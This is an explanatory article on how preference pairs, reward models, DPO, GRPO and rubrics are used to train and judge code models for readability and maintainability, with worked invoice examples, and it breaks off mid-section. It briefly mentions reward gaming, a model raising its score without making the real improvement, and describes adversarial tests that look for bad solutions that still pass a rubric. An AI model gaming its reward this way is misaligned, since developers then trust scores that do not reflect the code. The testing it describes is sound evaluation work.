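# Preference data and rubric rewards for code readability: how they are made, and whether training on them changes the code

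## What test results leave unscored, and how preference data can score it

Preference data and rubric rewards for code readability are training signals for language models that rank working programs by how easily a developer could read and change them. Most coding models learn from a different signal, the outcome of tests. The model's developers give it a programming problem and run each answer against unit tests, which call the code with known inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. They then use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make passing answers more likely. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a standard recipe for improving code generation. Tests check what a program does, so its readability doesn't affect the score.

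Take a function that adds up a company's overdue invoices. One version reads:

```python
def overdue_total(invoices, today):
    """Sum the unpaid invoices whose due date has passed."""
    total = 0
    for invoice in invoices:
        if not invoice["paid"] and invoice["due"] < today:
            total += invoice["amount"]
    return total
```

Another version does the same job:

```python
def overdue_total(a, t):
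    r = 0; i = 0
    while True:
        if i >= len(a): return r
        x = a[i]; i += 1
        if not x["paid"]:
            if not (x["due"] >= t): r = r + x["amount"]
            else: r = r + 0
        else: continue
```

Suppose there are four tests: an empty list gives 0, a paid invoice adds nothing, an unpaid invoice due yesterday adds its amount, and an unpaid invoice due today adds nothing. Both functions pass all four. They return the same total for every list of invoices, so more tests of the output would not separate them. A reader can find the rule in one line of the first function, but in the second has to work out that the loop's exit is its first line, that the double negative means "due before today", and that both `else` branches do nothing. A developer who later wants to exempt disputed invoices would see at once where to add the condition in the first function, but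 would have to trace the branches of the second before changing it.

A test reward is a training signal that depends only on whether the code passes its tests. Li and colleagues define two forms of it. The binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward is the share of tests the program passes, so a program that passes three out of four earns 0.75. Each of the functions above earns 1 under either form. The pass-rate reward gives finer grades than the binary one only among programs that fail at least one test. It also did not reliably improve correctness. When Li and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-4B with each reward, its first attempts solved 44.2% of the test problems under the pass-rate reward and 46.4% under the binary one.

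Models do produce such pairs. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) prints two functions that add up the list items at Fibonacci-numbered positions, one from a model trained with a code-quality score and one from a model trained without it. The model trained without the score wrote a function that imports a `math` module it never uses and catches an indexing error that cannot occur. The other function has type hints, which state what kind of value goes in and comes out, and it returns early when the list is empty. The early return is also redundant, because the rest of the function already gives 0 for an empty list, and a strict reviewer might remove it. Most developers would probably still prefer the second function, but once the tests pass, choosing the better one is partly a matter of judgment.

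### Readability and maintainability

Readability is how easily a developer can understand code, through its naming, structure, layout, comments and idiomatic style. *Learning a Metric for Code Readability* (Buse and Weimer, 2010) gives the standard definition, a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand. The study asked 120 computer science students to rate 100 short pieces of Java from 1 to 5, and deliberately left "readable" undefined to capture the students' own notions. Across the 12,000 ratings, a student's ranking of the pieces correlated with the group's average at 0.55, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement on exact scores was much weaker, at 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance. The students therefore shared a loose notion of readability, and agreed more on the order of the pieces than on their scores. This is one reason to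 ask people which of two programs is clearer instead of asking them to score each one.

Readers can also think code looks easy without having understood it. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) treats readability and comprehensibility as closely related but not equivalent, and notes that researchers commonly use one as a proxy for the other.

Maintainability is how easily developers can change code later without breaking it or the rest of the system. The international software quality standard, ISO/IEC 25010:2023, as reproduced on the software-architecture site arc42, defines it as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a product to correct it, improve it or adapt it to new requirements. Readability helps with this but does not guarantee it. If a model writes a clear function that duplicates one elsewhere in the project, developers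 must remember to fix both copies. Nobody can see the duplication from the function alone, so maintainability is harder to score than readability.

Readability and maintainability have to be broken into parts to be measured. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) splits readability into length, naming convention and comments, and maintainability into modularity and a "maintainability index", a formula that combines a program's size, its number of decision points and its share of comment lines. The paper also argues that no uniform standard fits every project, since one team wants `camelCase` names and another `snake_case`. Its benchmark therefore states the wanted style in each task and checks whether the model complied. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it leaves open what a model should write when nobody has specified a style, which training on preferences has to settle.

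### Analyzers, judges and developers

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that readability has no single objective criterion. It says that discussions of readability usually cite coding standards, measures of complexity, and how the code looks to a person. A quality signal can come from a program, a language model or people, and each source captures a different part of this list.

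An analyzer is a program that reports rule violations in code without running it. Robeyns and Aitchison combine several for Python. Pylint reports missing docstrings (the descriptions at the top of functions), poor names and functions with too many arguments; Radon measures how many paths run through the code; Vulture finds unused code; Mypy checks types. Running the whole set takes well under a second per attempt and gives the same result each time. But analyzers report only problems that someone has written a rule for. Pylint would flag the missing docstring in the tangled invoice function, but adding one that reads "Does the thing" would remove the warning. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* also cites earlier work that found McCabe's count of paths, the best-known complexity measure, ineffective as a measure of understandability.

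A judge is a language model that scores or ranks code. Unlike a rule, it can detect a misleading name or an uninformative docstring. An agentic judge can also search the repository and run checks, so it has some chance of finding the duplicated function. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists subjective bias, inconsistent criteria and incomplete coverage as faults of judges. It reports that giving judges a rubric (a written list of criteria, often with scales and weights) brought their scores closer to human evaluations and made different judge models agree more. Those judges scored functional correctness and visual quality from source code and screenshots, so the finding supports rubrics in general but is weaker evidence of how well a judge can score readability.

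Readable code is code that developers can understand, so their ratings are the standard for checking analyzers and judges. Developers are also slow, expensive and, as the students' ratings suggest, only moderately consistent. Their ratings can depend on surprising features. In Buse and Weimer's data, blank lines mattered more to readability than comments did. A training run may need scores for many thousands of programs, too many for people to read, so in practice developers rate a sample and analyzers or judges score the rest.

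In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between deterministic rewards from tools, such as tests and analyzers, and rewards from learned evaluators, which may drift as the underlying models change.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

A preference pair is two responses to the same task, one marked as better. The two invoice functions become a pair once the first is marked as better. The mark can come from a developer, a judge with a rubric, or the code's history, when a developer has replaced one version with another.

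Pairs record comparisons, but many training methods need a number for each response. A reward model is a model that learns from preference pairs to give a response such a number. The usual way to train one rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which assumes that each response has a hidden score and that the chance of one beating the other depends on the difference between their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

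$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the other one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The reward model, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, gives response $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. If the model scores the clear function 2 points above the tangled one, the predicted probability that the clear one is preferred is $\sigma(2)$, about 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores them equally, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

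The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a task leaves it unchanged. A reward model trained this way can therefore rank answers to one problem, but its raw scores for answers to different problems may not be comparable. Ranking is enough for best-of-n, which draws *n* answers from a model and keeps the one that a ranker scores highest, with no further training.

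### Training on pairs directly: DPO

To change the model that writes the code, the older route runs reinforcement learning against the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut. They showed that for the model that best solves this problem, the reward of a response equals a constant times the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become since the start, plus a term that depends only on the task. Put that into the Bradley–Terry formula and the extra term cancels, because both responses answer the same task. The coding model's own probabilities can then stand in for the reward, and no separate reward model is necessary. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO:

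$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, writes response $y$ to task $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. The log ratio $h(y)$ compares the two. It is 0 when training starts, positive if the model has become more likely to write $y$, and negative if it has become less likely. $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. The other symbols are defined above.

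The table shows this calculation for the invoice pair with $\beta = 0.1$. A log ratio of +2 means the model is about 7 times more likely to write that function than it was at the start, and −3 means it is about 20 times less likely. The margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log ratios.

| Situation | Log ratio, clear | Log ratio, tangled | Margin | σ(margin) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
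| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Clear rises, tangled falls | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Both fall, tangled by more | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Clear falls, tangled rises | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

With $\beta$ at 0.5, the shift in the second row would already reduce the loss to 0.08, so the model could fit the pair without moving far from the reference. The loss in the third row is the same as in the second, although the model has become less likely to write the clear function than before. The DPO loss falls as the gap between the two responses widens, which can happen without the good response becoming more likely. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that the model now writes clearer code.

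The formula also doesn't account for why a response was preferred. If the preferred functions in a dataset happen to be longer as well as clearer, the loss will push the model towards both. The source of the responses matters too. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the pairs. When the pairs come from elsewhere, they first train the reference model on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch. Code that people wrote for their own projects falls into this second case.

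### Why all passing attempts tie: GRPO

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is reinforcement learning that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, drew 64 attempts at each mathematics question and compared each one with the average of its group. That comparison gives every attempt an "advantage":

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\varepsilon}$$

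$G$ is the number of attempts at the task, $r_i$ the reward of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ its advantage. $\operatorname{mean}$ and $\operatorname{std}$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Li and colleagues include $\varepsilon$, a tiny positive number, to prevent division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

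Say a model makes eight attempts at the invoice task, of which five pass and three fail. Under the binary reward the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.484. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of +0.77 and each failing one −1.29. If the clear and the tangled function are among the five, both get +0.77. This holds for any group: within it, the advantage depends on nothing but $r_i$, and $r_i$ is 1 for every attempt that passes. Training then reinforces the tangled function exactly as it reinforces the clear one. (The original method also averages over the tokens, or word pieces, of each attempt, so a token in a longer attempt counts for less. Passing attempts can differ in that respect, but only by length.)

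If all eight attempts at a task pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO tested on mathematics, discards such tasks and samples others. It shows that the share of tasks on which every attempt passes keeps growing during training. Discarding them makes sense if correctness is the only aim, but they are the most useful tasks for readability, because all eight solutions work and can be compared on clarity alone.

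A quality score can distinguish between attempts that all pass the tests. Suppose a judge scores four passing attempts 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4. With those scores as rewards, the advantages become +1.41, +0.47, −0.94 and −0.94, so training now favors the first attempt. But scores of 0.63, 0.61, 0.58 and 0.58 give practically the same advantages, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that advantages are larger where rewards vary little within a group. Random differences of a few hundredths in a judge's scores will therefore produce updates as large as those produced by real differences in quality.

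### The order of the work

To supply the missing signal, someone first has to write down what counts as readable or maintainable, in enough detail for two readers to apply it the same way. The next step is to collect many preference pairs or scores from a judge, from commits (the recorded changes in a project's history) or from code that a developer or a model has repaired. The judge needs to be checked against developers before training, because with either DPO or GRPO the model learns the judge's mistakes. The model is then trained on the pairs or with the score as a reward. It may also learn reward gaming, which means raising the score without making the improvement that the score was meant to track.

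The last step is measurement, which needs a measure that played no part in producing the training signal. Kadam (2026) insists on this in *Beyond Passing Tests*, after reviewing 628 studies. If Pylint's findings supplied the reward, fewer Pylint findings after training show that the model learned what it was rewarded for. Pylint cannot measure whether a developer can now read the code faster or change it without breaking something.

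## Writing the rubric: criteria, scales and weights

Anyone writing a rubric for code has to decide how many criteria the judge will score and on what scale, whether the same criteria can apply to every task, and which faults should fail a program regardless of its other merits. Published rubrics differ on all of these. Most of the detailed ones are for patches (sets of changes to an existing project's files), because developers normally review code as patches.

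### One score or separate criteria, graded or yes/no

An overall score takes the least work. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) used one as a baseline, with a judge that compared each patch with a reference patch and scored it from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the patch did the same as the reference, solved the problem, handled unusual inputs and followed best practices. A 4 meant a correct patch with small differences from the reference in approach or style. A patch that was clearer than the reference could therefore get a 4 for being different, and a reader could not tell the reason from the score.

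Separate criteria show where a patch lost points, and the rubric's writer can set how much each one counts. CodeUltraFeedback, a preference dataset, uses five criteria, and so does the grader that Xiaomi used to train its MiMo models. Rubrics for a single task often have more. Raghavendra and colleagues explain in *Agentic Rubrics* (2026) that with 22 criteria a judge can separate a patch that meets 18 from one that meets 15, but with five the two may tie. Adding criteria on the same subject also implicitly increases its weight, since three criteria about naming make naming count three times.

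A graded scale needs a description of every grade, or one judge's 3 will be another's 4, while a yes/no criterion has only one boundary to describe. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with rubrics written by software engineers, uses only yes/no criteria. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74 to 0.84 between pairs of judge models and 0.78 to 0.88 between individual models and human graders. The students in Buse and Weimer's study reached 0.18 when they scored readability from 1 to 5.

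The scale can't explain all of that gap. The students gave opinions, while the *SWE Atlas* graders checked whether a stated condition held. The judge's prompt includes an instruction to ignore whether the condition is desirable. High agreement therefore shows that the criteria are clear, but whether they are the right ones depends on the engineers who wrote them. As a check, three experts reviewed every task, and the team removed any criterion that at least two of them called invalid, ambiguous or over-prescriptive.

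Yes/no criteria don't capture differences of degree. A function with one obscure name and a function with twenty both fail "every name describes what it holds". The writer can split such a criterion into smaller ones, or let the judge give a graded score and set a pass mark.

### The same criteria everywhere, or criteria for one repository

A general rubric takes little work because someone writes it once, and using it for every task means that all the scores measure the same things. It suits properties that mean the same thing in every project, such as the absence of unused code. It works less well for conventions that differ between projects, such as the choice between `camelCase` and `snake_case` names, an example from Zheng and colleagues.

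A judge that sees only the patch also can't apply a general criterion against duplicated code. Someone who has read the repository can write a specific one, such as "The patch calls the existing `is_overdue` function instead of comparing the dates again", which any judge can check from the patch alone.

But a developer might have a good reason to replace `is_overdue`, and the criterion would then penalize a good patch. A criterion is over-specified when it penalizes good code because whoever wrote the criterion had a different solution in mind. Over-specification is the main risk of writing criteria for one task, and much of the work described below aims to avoid it.

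### FrontierCode: rubrics from the maintainers

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of how to write a rubric for code quality. FrontierCode is a benchmark of 150 tasks in real open-source projects, made by the AI coding company Cognition. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they do not end up in training sets, but writing a rubric for training would raise the same problems.

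More than 20 developers who maintain the projects wrote the rubrics, and they spent over 40 hours on each task. Their criteria describe what they would want before merging a patch (accepting it into the project). The criteria cover six areas: whether the patch solves the problem, whether it breaks anything else, whether it passes the project's build and style checks, whether its tests capture the wanted behavior, whether it changes only what it needs to, and whether the code is readable, well designed and consistent with the project's conventions.

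Programs check every criterion they can. For instance, the grader runs the model's new tests on the unrepaired code, where they must fail. A language model scores criteria such as readability and idiom against a written prompt, and each criterion passes if its score reaches a threshold.

The maintainer also marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers are faults that would stop a merge. They include incorrect behavior, but also some problems of performance or scope. Non-blockers are usually matters of style, type safety and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted total of the criteria it passes. As a weighted average, the score is

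$$S=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the patch fails any blocker}\\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not.

### Two patches with the same behavior

One FrontierCode task comes from a C++ project called jsonschema. It asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix `warning:` to a message and prints it to standard error, the output stream for error messages. Every warning in the project should then use it. Some warnings run over several lines. With the message text changed and shortened, the maintainer wanted them to look like this:

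```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all schema identifiers.\n"
              << "References to them may break.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8, the best-scoring model when the benchmark came out, consistently wrote the equivalent of this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all schema identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "References to them may break.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is the C++ name for standard error, so both versions print the same text to the same place, and a test of the output will pass both. But the second version is correct only as long as `LOG_WARNING()` writes to `std::cerr`. If the maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first version will write the whole message to the file, while the second version will write the first line to the file and the second line to the screen. To fix this, the maintainer has to find every place where the model split a warning. The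 two versions are about equally easy to read, so the difference is in maintainability, and the maintainer made it a blocker.

The table scores three patches for this task. Patches A and C use the first version, and patch B uses the second. Patch C has an untidy helper function and no useful test. Only the criterion about multi-line warnings comes from Lu and colleagues' account of the rubric. The other criteria and all the weights are illustrative.

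| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings have the prefix and go to standard error | yes | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The whole of each multi-line warning goes through `LOG_WARNING()` | yes | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The patch changes no unrelated files | yes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The new test fails on the old code | no | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The helper matches the style of the code around it | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
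| **Weighted average** | | | 11/12 = 0.92 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| **Score after applying blockers** | | | 0.92 | 0 | 0.75 |

Patches B and C have the same weighted average, but B's final score is zero because it fails a blocker. The choice of blockers can therefore matter more than any of the weights.

A zero makes sense if the question is whether the maintainer would merge the patch. It would work less well as a training reward, because patch B would get the same score as code that doesn't compile. A whole GRPO group could also tie at zero, which would probably happen often if the model makes the same mistake consistently. A team using this rubric for training might do better to reserve zero for broken code and give the design fault a large weight.

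### Trying to break the rubric

Before a FrontierCode task goes into use, the maintainer who wrote it acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and looks for a wrong or incomplete solution that still passes the rubric. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looks for such solutions too. Any solution they find points to a loose or missing criterion.

The maintainer then writes a valid solution different from the original. If it fails the rubric, the rubric is too rigid. In the warning task, a programmer could join the lines into one string and send that to `LOG_WARNING()`, which would be just as safe to change later. This solution would wrongly fail a criterion requiring a chain of `<<` operators, but it passes under the wording in the table.

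To calibrate the rubric, the maintainer also writes four solutions meant to get different scores between 0 and 100%. If a mediocre solution and a good one get the same score, the criteria or the weights need adjusting. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review the task, and most tasks go back for revision several times.

All of this tests a rubric mainly against its own author's judgment. Lu and colleagues do not report whether a second maintainer of the same project would choose the same blockers, or how often the judge's readability verdicts match a maintainer's. Their headline figure is an 81% improvement in grading errors over other benchmarks. They describe this in one place as fewer wrong solutions accepted and in another as fewer errors of both kinds, but neither measures agreement about quality.

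### Agents that write the rubric

Few training projects could get 40 hours of a maintainer's time per task. Raghavendra and colleagues gave the work to an agent, a language model that can search a repository, read its files and run commands. For each issue (a bug report or a request for a change), the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, explored the repository for up to 30 turns and wrote an average of more than 20 yes/no criteria. Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have).

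The criteria fall under four headings, which the paper calls axes. "File change" covers whether the edits are small and in the right place. "Spec alignment" covers whether the patch does what the issue requires. "Integrity" rules out weakened tests, mass renaming and needless dependencies. "Runtime" covers how the code will behave when it runs. A second model, GPT-5, marks each criterion by reading the patch, without running any code. The score is the weighted average in the formula above, with no blockers.

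Raghavendra and colleagues tested the rubrics by best-of-n selection on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from Python projects. Two models each wrote 16 patches per issue, and the researchers used the rubric scores to choose one. The table gives the percentage of issues on which the chosen patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

| Way of choosing among 16 patches | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
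|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Tests from an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Overall judge score, no rubric | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Rubric from an agent | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The rubric scores also agreed well with the hidden tests. On Qwen3-32B's patches their ROC-AUC was 0.886, so a randomly chosen passing patch would score above a randomly chosen failing one about 89% of the time. When the same model wrote rubrics from the issue alone, without reading the repository, the chosen patches solved 4.0 percentage points fewer issues for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points fewer for Qwen3-Coder.

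*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to measure patches instead of choosing among them. Its main change, meant to reduce over-specification, is to tell the agent to write criteria that any correct solution can meet and not to require a particular location in the code unless the issue specifies one. A rubric costs about 25 cents and each judgment about half a cent.

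They checked the scores against test results for 7,291 patches that 15 coding systems had submitted to SWE-bench Verified. On the 400 issues that had both passing and failing patches, a passing patch outscored a failing one for the same issue 82.6% of the time on average, with ties counting as half. (The set of patches is different, and the comparison stays within each issue, so this figure and the 0.886 are not directly comparable.)

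Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated runs of the judge. When Gerek and colleagues had the judge score the same patches five times against one rubric, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.020. When the agent wrote three rubrics for the same issue, the standard deviation between them was 0.081. Any two of these rubrics gave exactly the same ranking of four sample patches on only about a third of the issues. A team that trains on such scores should keep one rubric per task, so that the judge applies the same criteria to competing answers. Even then, which answer scores highest will depend partly on which rubric the agent wrote.

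Some scores were also plainly wrong. Four systems submitted the same one-line change to a setting in Django, a web framework; three received 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. Another patch scored 0.94 although a stray line prevented Python from importing the file. No criterion covered syntax, and the judge did not run the code. A blocking build check, as in FrontierCode, would have reduced that score to zero.

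### How much of these rubrics concerns quality

Neither paper reports how many of its criteria concern quality and how many concern correctness, but both print complete examples. The three rubrics that Raghavendra and colleagues print have 67 criteria. Of these, 33 are on the spec alignment and runtime axes, which mostly concern correctness. Many of the other 34, on the file change and integrity axes, also concern correctness. For example, one requires the patch to set a particular attribute before a particular call, and several protect existing behavior.

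None of the 67 criteria covers names, explanatory comments, layout or clarity. The two closest forbid unnecessary imports and unnecessary complexity. About nine more limit which parts of the project the patch may change, which matters for maintainability. Even if all of these count as quality criteria, they make up only about a sixth of the total.

The three rubrics that Gerek and colleagues print have 28 criteria. Four limit the scope of the patch and two require updated documentation, together about a fifth of the total. None concerns readability. The examples in both papers were chosen to show disagreements between rubrics and tests, so other rubrics may differ. Still, the instructions to the agents also mainly emphasize correctness, scope and compatibility.

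Both teams also validated their rubrics in ways that disfavor quality criteria. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 sort criteria into useful and less useful categories, and the less useful ones include "Style Nit", for style criteria that don't affect behavior. In Gerek and colleagues' study, the integrity axis alone ranked passing patches above failing ones only 58% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 76% or 77% for each of the other three axes. They point out that a patch can avoid mass renaming and needless dependencies without fixing the bug.

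A readability criterion would have the same problem, since the clarity of code doesn't determine whether it is correct. Gerek and colleagues chose their instructions to the agent through an automated search that rewarded agreement with test results, so nothing in the search favored keeping criteria about readability. Their results are good evidence that an agent's rubric can approximate tests, but little evidence about whether it can recognize readable code.

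The refactoring tasks in *SWE Atlas* are a better model for a quality rubric. In these tasks, the model must restructure code without changing its behavior. The rubrics average 17.4 criteria, such as removing duplication, moving code into a shared module and deleting definitions that are no longer used. Models passed the tests on 60% to 80% of these tasks, but the share where they met every required criterion was roughly 15 to 40 percentage points lower. Criteria about documentation do not affect whether a solution passes.

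### Replacing "best practice" with something a judge can check

Vague criteria leave each judge to decide what counts as meeting them. In *Agentic Rubrics*, Raghavendra and colleagues illustrate this with a Django issue. An agent without access to the repository might ask only that the patch touch "the right code path" and fix the filtering. After reading the repository, it might name the file to change, the interface to preserve and the unusual case to handle.

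The second version is much easier to check, but it combines three requirements, even though the team's own instructions call for one per criterion. A patch that meets only two of the three therefore gets no credit. The second version also requires a specific file, which Gerek and colleagues would allow only if the issue required it.

Two judges who agree about the code can still disagree on whether it meets the criterion "The function follows best practice", because they differ on what "best practice" covers. One judge might pass the clearer of the two invoice functions from the previous section for its docstring and descriptive names. Another might fail it because it has no type hints or uses a loop where Python's `sum` would do.

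To rewrite the criterion, start from a complaint that a reviewer would make about the tangled function, such as that some of its branches do nothing. Then turn the complaint into one condition that a judge can check in the code: "Every branch in `overdue_total` affects the result or ends the loop." Both judges will now fail the tangled function, which has a branch that adds 0 to the total. Both will pass the clear one, and also a version that uses `sum`, so the criterion does not prescribe a particular solution. Other vague criteria can go the same way:

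| Vague criterion | Why judges may disagree | Rewritten criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Follows best practice | Each judge has a different list of practices | Every branch in `overdue_total` affects the result or ends the loop |
| Has good names | Some judges accept short names in short functions | Each parameter's name tells the reader what it holds: `invoices` passes and `a` fails |
| Is well documented | Some judges look for a docstring, others at what it says | The docstring states which invoices count toward the total; "Does the thing" fails |

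Precise criteria capture fewer aspects of readability than vague ones, so a function could meet all three in the table and still be hard to follow. FrontierCode's cheating test also applies here. If the rubric writer can produce an unreadable function that passes, the rubric needs another criterion.

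## Having a language model score the responses: CodeUltraFeedback and JetBrains Mellum

Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2026) used GPT-3.5 to score thousands of responses against a rubric when they built CodeUltraFeedback, a preference dataset that they first posted in 2024. They then trained CodeLlama on the dataset and measured the result, so their work covers every step from instructions to trained model. The journal version came out in March 2026, but the models they used, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and CodeLlama, date from 2023 or earlier, and the results are best read as historical.

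### Five criteria and 40,000 responses

CodeUltraFeedback has 10,000 coding instructions from Magicoder Evol-Instruct, a public collection of instructions with answers by GPT-4. Four models from a pool of 14 answered each instruction, which makes 40,000 responses. The pool ranges from small open models such as WizardLM-7B to GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo then scored every response from 1 to 5 and explained each score.

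Each instruction comes with one of five criteria, and the judge scores the four responses on that criterion. The judge's prompt for each criterion contains a short description of what to assess, four questions, and a description of each grade.

| Criterion | What the four questions cover |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | Whether the response does what the user asked, and whether any departures are necessary |
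| Code explanation | Whether the explanation that comes with the code is clear, deep, relevant and accessible |
| Complexity and efficiency | Running time, use of memory and other resources, choice of algorithm, optimization |
| Readability | Whether the code and its comments are clear, the comments concise and relevant, and the whole easy to grasp for users of varying backgrounds |
| Coding style | Whether the code is easy to read, easy to modify, efficient, and idiomatic for its language |

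Readability and coding style are two of the five criteria, so about two-fifths of the data concerns them. Only one question, in the style prompt, covers maintainability. The judge sees one response to one instruction without a surrounding repository, so it can only guess how well the code would work in a larger project. The explanation criterion grades the text that accompanies the code, which a developer won't find in the file later, so it doesn't count as a third readability criterion.

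### A readability prompt that is mostly about comments

Three of the four questions in the readability prompt and all five grade descriptions mention comments or documentation. A response gets a 1 if its code is hard to follow and has little or no helpful documentation, and a 5 if the code is clear and the comments are clear, concise and comprehensive. The prompt never mentions names, layout or code structure, although a judge may take them into account under "clarity".

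The dataset also has ten short principles for each criterion, which describe what an assistant should aim for. All ten readability principles include writing comments and documentation.

Comments do help readers, but this emphasis leaves room for code that is well documented and still badly written. Here is the tangled invoice function with documentation added:

```python
def overdue_total(a, t):
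    """Add up the unpaid invoices in list a that were due before date t."""
    r = 0; i = 0  # r is the running total, i the position in the list
    while True:
        if i >= len(a): return r  # stop at the end of the list
        x = a[i]; i += 1
        if not x["paid"]:
            if not (x["due"] >= t): r = r + x["amount"]  # overdue
            else: r = r + 0  # not overdue yet
        else: continue  # already paid
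```

This version is easier to follow than before, but it still has the double negative, the one-letter names and the branches that do nothing. A judge that follows the prompt closely could give it a 4 and give a plainly written function with no comments a 3.

The style prompt is broader but vaguer. It instructs the model to judge how well the code adheres to "the best practices of the language". It also includes efficiency, so a function's speed can make up for its being hard to read.

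### From scores to pairs

Weyssow and colleagues kept 500 instructions for testing and made one preference pair from the responses to each of the other 9,500. They used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one, and broke ties at random.

Suppose the judge gives four responses to the invoice task the scores 4, 4, 3 and 2. The rule picks either of the 4s as the preferred response and the 2 as the rejected one, and the other two aren't used in training. This wastes data, since four responses could make up to six pairs, but a noisy judge is least likely to have put the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses in the wrong order.

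This step discards the size of the gap between the scores. DPO treats a 5 against a 1 the same as a 4 against a 3, although the second pair is much more likely to be ranked in the wrong order. Requiring a gap of at least two points would have removed the most doubtful pairs but made the dataset smaller.

If the criteria are evenly spread, about 1,900 of the 9,500 pairs rest on readability scores and another 1,900 on style scores. The remaining 5,700 rest on other criteria, which can favor less readable code. For example, a response can win its pair on efficiency because it packs a calculation into one dense expression, and DPO will then make that way of writing more likely.

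Most pairs also compare responses from two different models, so the preferred response may differ from the rejected one in every way that a strong model differs from a weak one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the highest average scores. The team points out that some other model wrote the best response for 73% of the instructions, which should keep a model trained on the data from imitating a single source. That figure is less impressive than it looks because, if the four models for each instruction were drawn at random from the 14, about half of the instructions would have had no response from either GPT model, and another model's response would have been the best by default.

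### Training CodeLlama and scoring it on CODAL-Bench

The team trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers, in this case GPT-4's answers to about 100,000 other instructions from Magicoder Evol-Instruct. The second was DPO, with five passes through the 9,500 pairs. The whole experiment ran on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. To separate the effects of the two stages, the team also trained one version with SFT alone and one with DPO alone.

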